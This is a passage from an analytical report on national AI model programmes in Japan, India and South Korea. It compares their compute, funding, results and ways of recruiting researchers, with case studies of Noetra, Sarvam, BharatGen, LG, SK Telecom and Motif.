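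### Japan's models and the team at Noetra

Japan's two best-known families of home-built models are Sarashina, from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions, and PLaMo, from Preferred Networks. SB Intuitions built its largest openly released model in 2024 by copying parts of a 70-billion-parameter model eight times and training the result further. It has also trained a model with about 460 billion parameters, but has not published enough detail to estimate the training FLOP. Both companies have mostly tested their models in Japanese, which makes the models hard to compare with Motif 3.

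Several Japanese developers got their first large allocation of compute through GENIAC, a scheme the economy ministry started in February 2024 to pay for rented GPUs, typically for about half a year at a time. The first round supported ten projects, including PLaMo-100B and the National Institute of Informatics' LLM-jp-3 172B, and the next two rounds supported at least twenty each.

GENIAC spread experience widely, which Japan needed, but its half-year grants leave little time to learn from a failed run and try again. They also encouraged many separate teams, whereas Noetra brings together two of the strongest. The former head of the Sarashina project runs Noetra, and Preferred Networks has lent it engineers. IDC says they are among the few people in Japan who can build a foundation model from scratch, and considers the technical side "on solid ground".

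That judgement is fair for the work Noetra will do before 2028 but too generous for the new cluster, because a 90-day run there would be more than 150 times larger than LLM-jp-3's, the largest Japanese run in the table. Chips fail far more often in a run of that size, and design mistakes that barely matter in a small model can ruin a large one. The team would first need to do several runs of intermediate size on rented machines.

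*Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Noetra began full-scale research in July 2026. Noetra doesn't appear to have released any part of its planned reasoning model by early December. IDC suggests judging that model partly by what Noetra chose to leave out. A modest model that does well on factory tasks would be a better sign than a general one that does everything slightly worse than a free Chinese model.

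### Sarvam and India's other projects

The Indian government has chosen 20 foundation-model projects to support and lets the developers keep the intellectual property. Twelve are for large multimodal models and eight are for small language models. In August 2026 the government named four developers that had already launched something: Sarvam, BharatGen, the speech company Gnani.ai and the video company Avataar (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*).

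Sarvam is the furthest ahead in language models. In 2025 it released Sarvam-M, adapted from an open model by the French company Mistral. Less than a year later it had trained models with 30 and 105 billion parameters from scratch. The larger model still trails the best US model in science.

The shortfall probably wasn't due to a lack of chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, the final run for Sarvam 105B would have needed only about half a million of the 18 million GPU-hours in the company's allocation. Even the 1,504 GPUs that Yotta had running by mid-2025 could have completed that run six times in 90 days. Much of the allocation presumably went to experiments, the smaller model and later training stages, and some may have gone unused.

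The government also expects to own 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam. In return for the subsidised GPUs, the company issued debentures (a form of debt) that must later convert into shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. They were due to convert during a $300 million funding round that valued Sarvam at about $1.5 billion. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. The IndiaAI Mission's first GPU subsidies came to about $12 million in total, most of it for Sarvam, so the state could recover its money if the valuation holds. But such a small stake gives the government almost no say over what Sarvam trains or who can use its models.

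BharatGen, a group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has received far more support. In 2025 the mission allotted it about ₹9.9 billion (about $106 million), with the aim of eventually building a trillion-parameter model. By early 2026 it had released a 17-billion-parameter model for India's 22 official languages. That model suits the mission's language goals, but it doesn't yet test whether BharatGen can manage a large training run.

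### How much of the gap is compute

The South Korean contest comes closest to a controlled experiment. Four teams had about the same number of state GPUs, and their scores ranged from 31 to 47. Kan and colleagues say that a gap of 10 points or more on this index has nearly always meant a large jump in ability, such as the one between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. LG and SK Telecom could add chips of their own, so more hardware can't explain Motif's lead.

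The teams had different goals, so this isn't a clean experiment. SK Telecom also built models for images, audio and speech during the round, and LG was testing how to make its model larger. Kan and colleagues accept that Motif may have done some tuning to score well on well-known benchmarks. But Upstage also beat both large companies with a small model, so the test alone probably doesn't explain Motif's result.

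LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, which is three times as large as its predecessor, is the clearest case of extra size not helping. 정 (2026) reports in *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니* that LG expanded an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, a method called upcycling. This saves time, but the enlarged model starts with the old one's weaknesses. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, admitted that the improvement might look modest, but argued that LG had to go through this stage because small models alone won't close the gap with the largest US companies (안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). He may be right, since a team can't learn to train large models without some disappointing results.

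SK Telecom's A.X K2 has more total parameters than A.X K1, but both use about 33 billion per token, so training takes about the same compute per token. SK Telecom reports that the average score on 14 benchmarks rose by 32 percentage points in about seven months. Better data, better methods and more post-training must account for much of that gain.

In December 2024, Japan's National Institute of Informatics and DeepSeek released models within days of each other. Training LLM-jp-3 172B took about two-thirds as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3. Its developers reported that it had passed GPT-3.5, a US model then two years old, while DeepSeek-V3 competed with the best US models. The Japanese model used all 172 billion parameters for every token, so the team had enough compute for only 2.1 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on seven times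 as much text. DeepSeek had also spent more than a year building smaller models on chips it controlled. The institute's model came from a public research project that wanted to publish its data and methods, so the project was not really competing with DeepSeek.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. Sarvam, SB Intuitions and probably SK Telecom have all had access to more computing power than that. All three could therefore have trained a better model on the chips they had.

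But good methods can't fully make up for limited compute. Motif joined the contest in February 2026 and released its model in July. In those five months, 768 B200s could perform at most about 9×10²⁴ FLOP, including all the failed experiments. If the final model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training run took about 1.6×10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a three-hundredth of Grok 4's. A small team can reach tenth place with this much compute, partly by using methods that larger labs have already tested. To reach first place, it would have to find new methods, which takes far more experiments than 768 GPUs allow. The contest's participants made a similar point to the ministry, saying that competing at the frontier would need a single, concentrated effort (Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

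More chips would therefore help the three countries most if they went to teams that already use their chips well. Ten times as many GPUs would probably do more for Motif than for LG, at least at first. Sarvam might gain more from another year of experiments on its present allocation than from a larger cluster.

### Finding and keeping people

At the start of the contest, the South Korean government offered each team about $1.4 million to hire researchers from overseas. This was the country's main attempt to recruit from abroad, and only Upstage accepted. It isn't clear why the others declined, but the money would not have been enough to hire many top researchers. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

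The draft budget for 2027 sets aside 25 billion won ($19 million) to train specialists in generative AI, less than 1 per cent of what the government plans to spend on the 10,000 Rubin GPUs. The frontier project could hire people with its own money, and a large cluster gives researchers a good reason to join, but building a team takes longer than installing a rack of GPUs.

Japan has had some success in attracting researchers through start-ups. Llion Jones and David Ha, both formerly of Google, founded Sakana AI in Tokyo in 2023. Jones and seven others wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Two of his co-authors, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, took their first degrees in India but did that work in the United States. India produces people who can do frontier research, but a 40 per cent subsidy on GPU rental gives them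 little reason to return.

Countries can also make better use of the people they have. Ryu acknowledged that eliminations in the South Korean contest left companies with a stigma, and the contest kept the best engineers in competing teams. Those teams have since begun to work together. In August 2026 Naver Cloud and LG teamed up to bid for a state contract to build a cybersecurity model, and SK Telecom recruited Upstage for a rival bid, according to 최 (2026), in *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁⋯네이버클라우드·LG CNS vs SKT·업스테이지 '2파전'*.

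Motif is the most urgent case because Kan and colleagues think it may have to leave South Korea to find money and chips. Ryu wants start-ups to have a fair chance of joining the frontier project, but participants have to match the government's 4.7 trillion won with private money. Motif has raised $17 million, so it could take part only alongside a much larger company. The ministry hasn't decided whether to allow foreign investment, which could be the easiest way for a company like Motif to raise its share.
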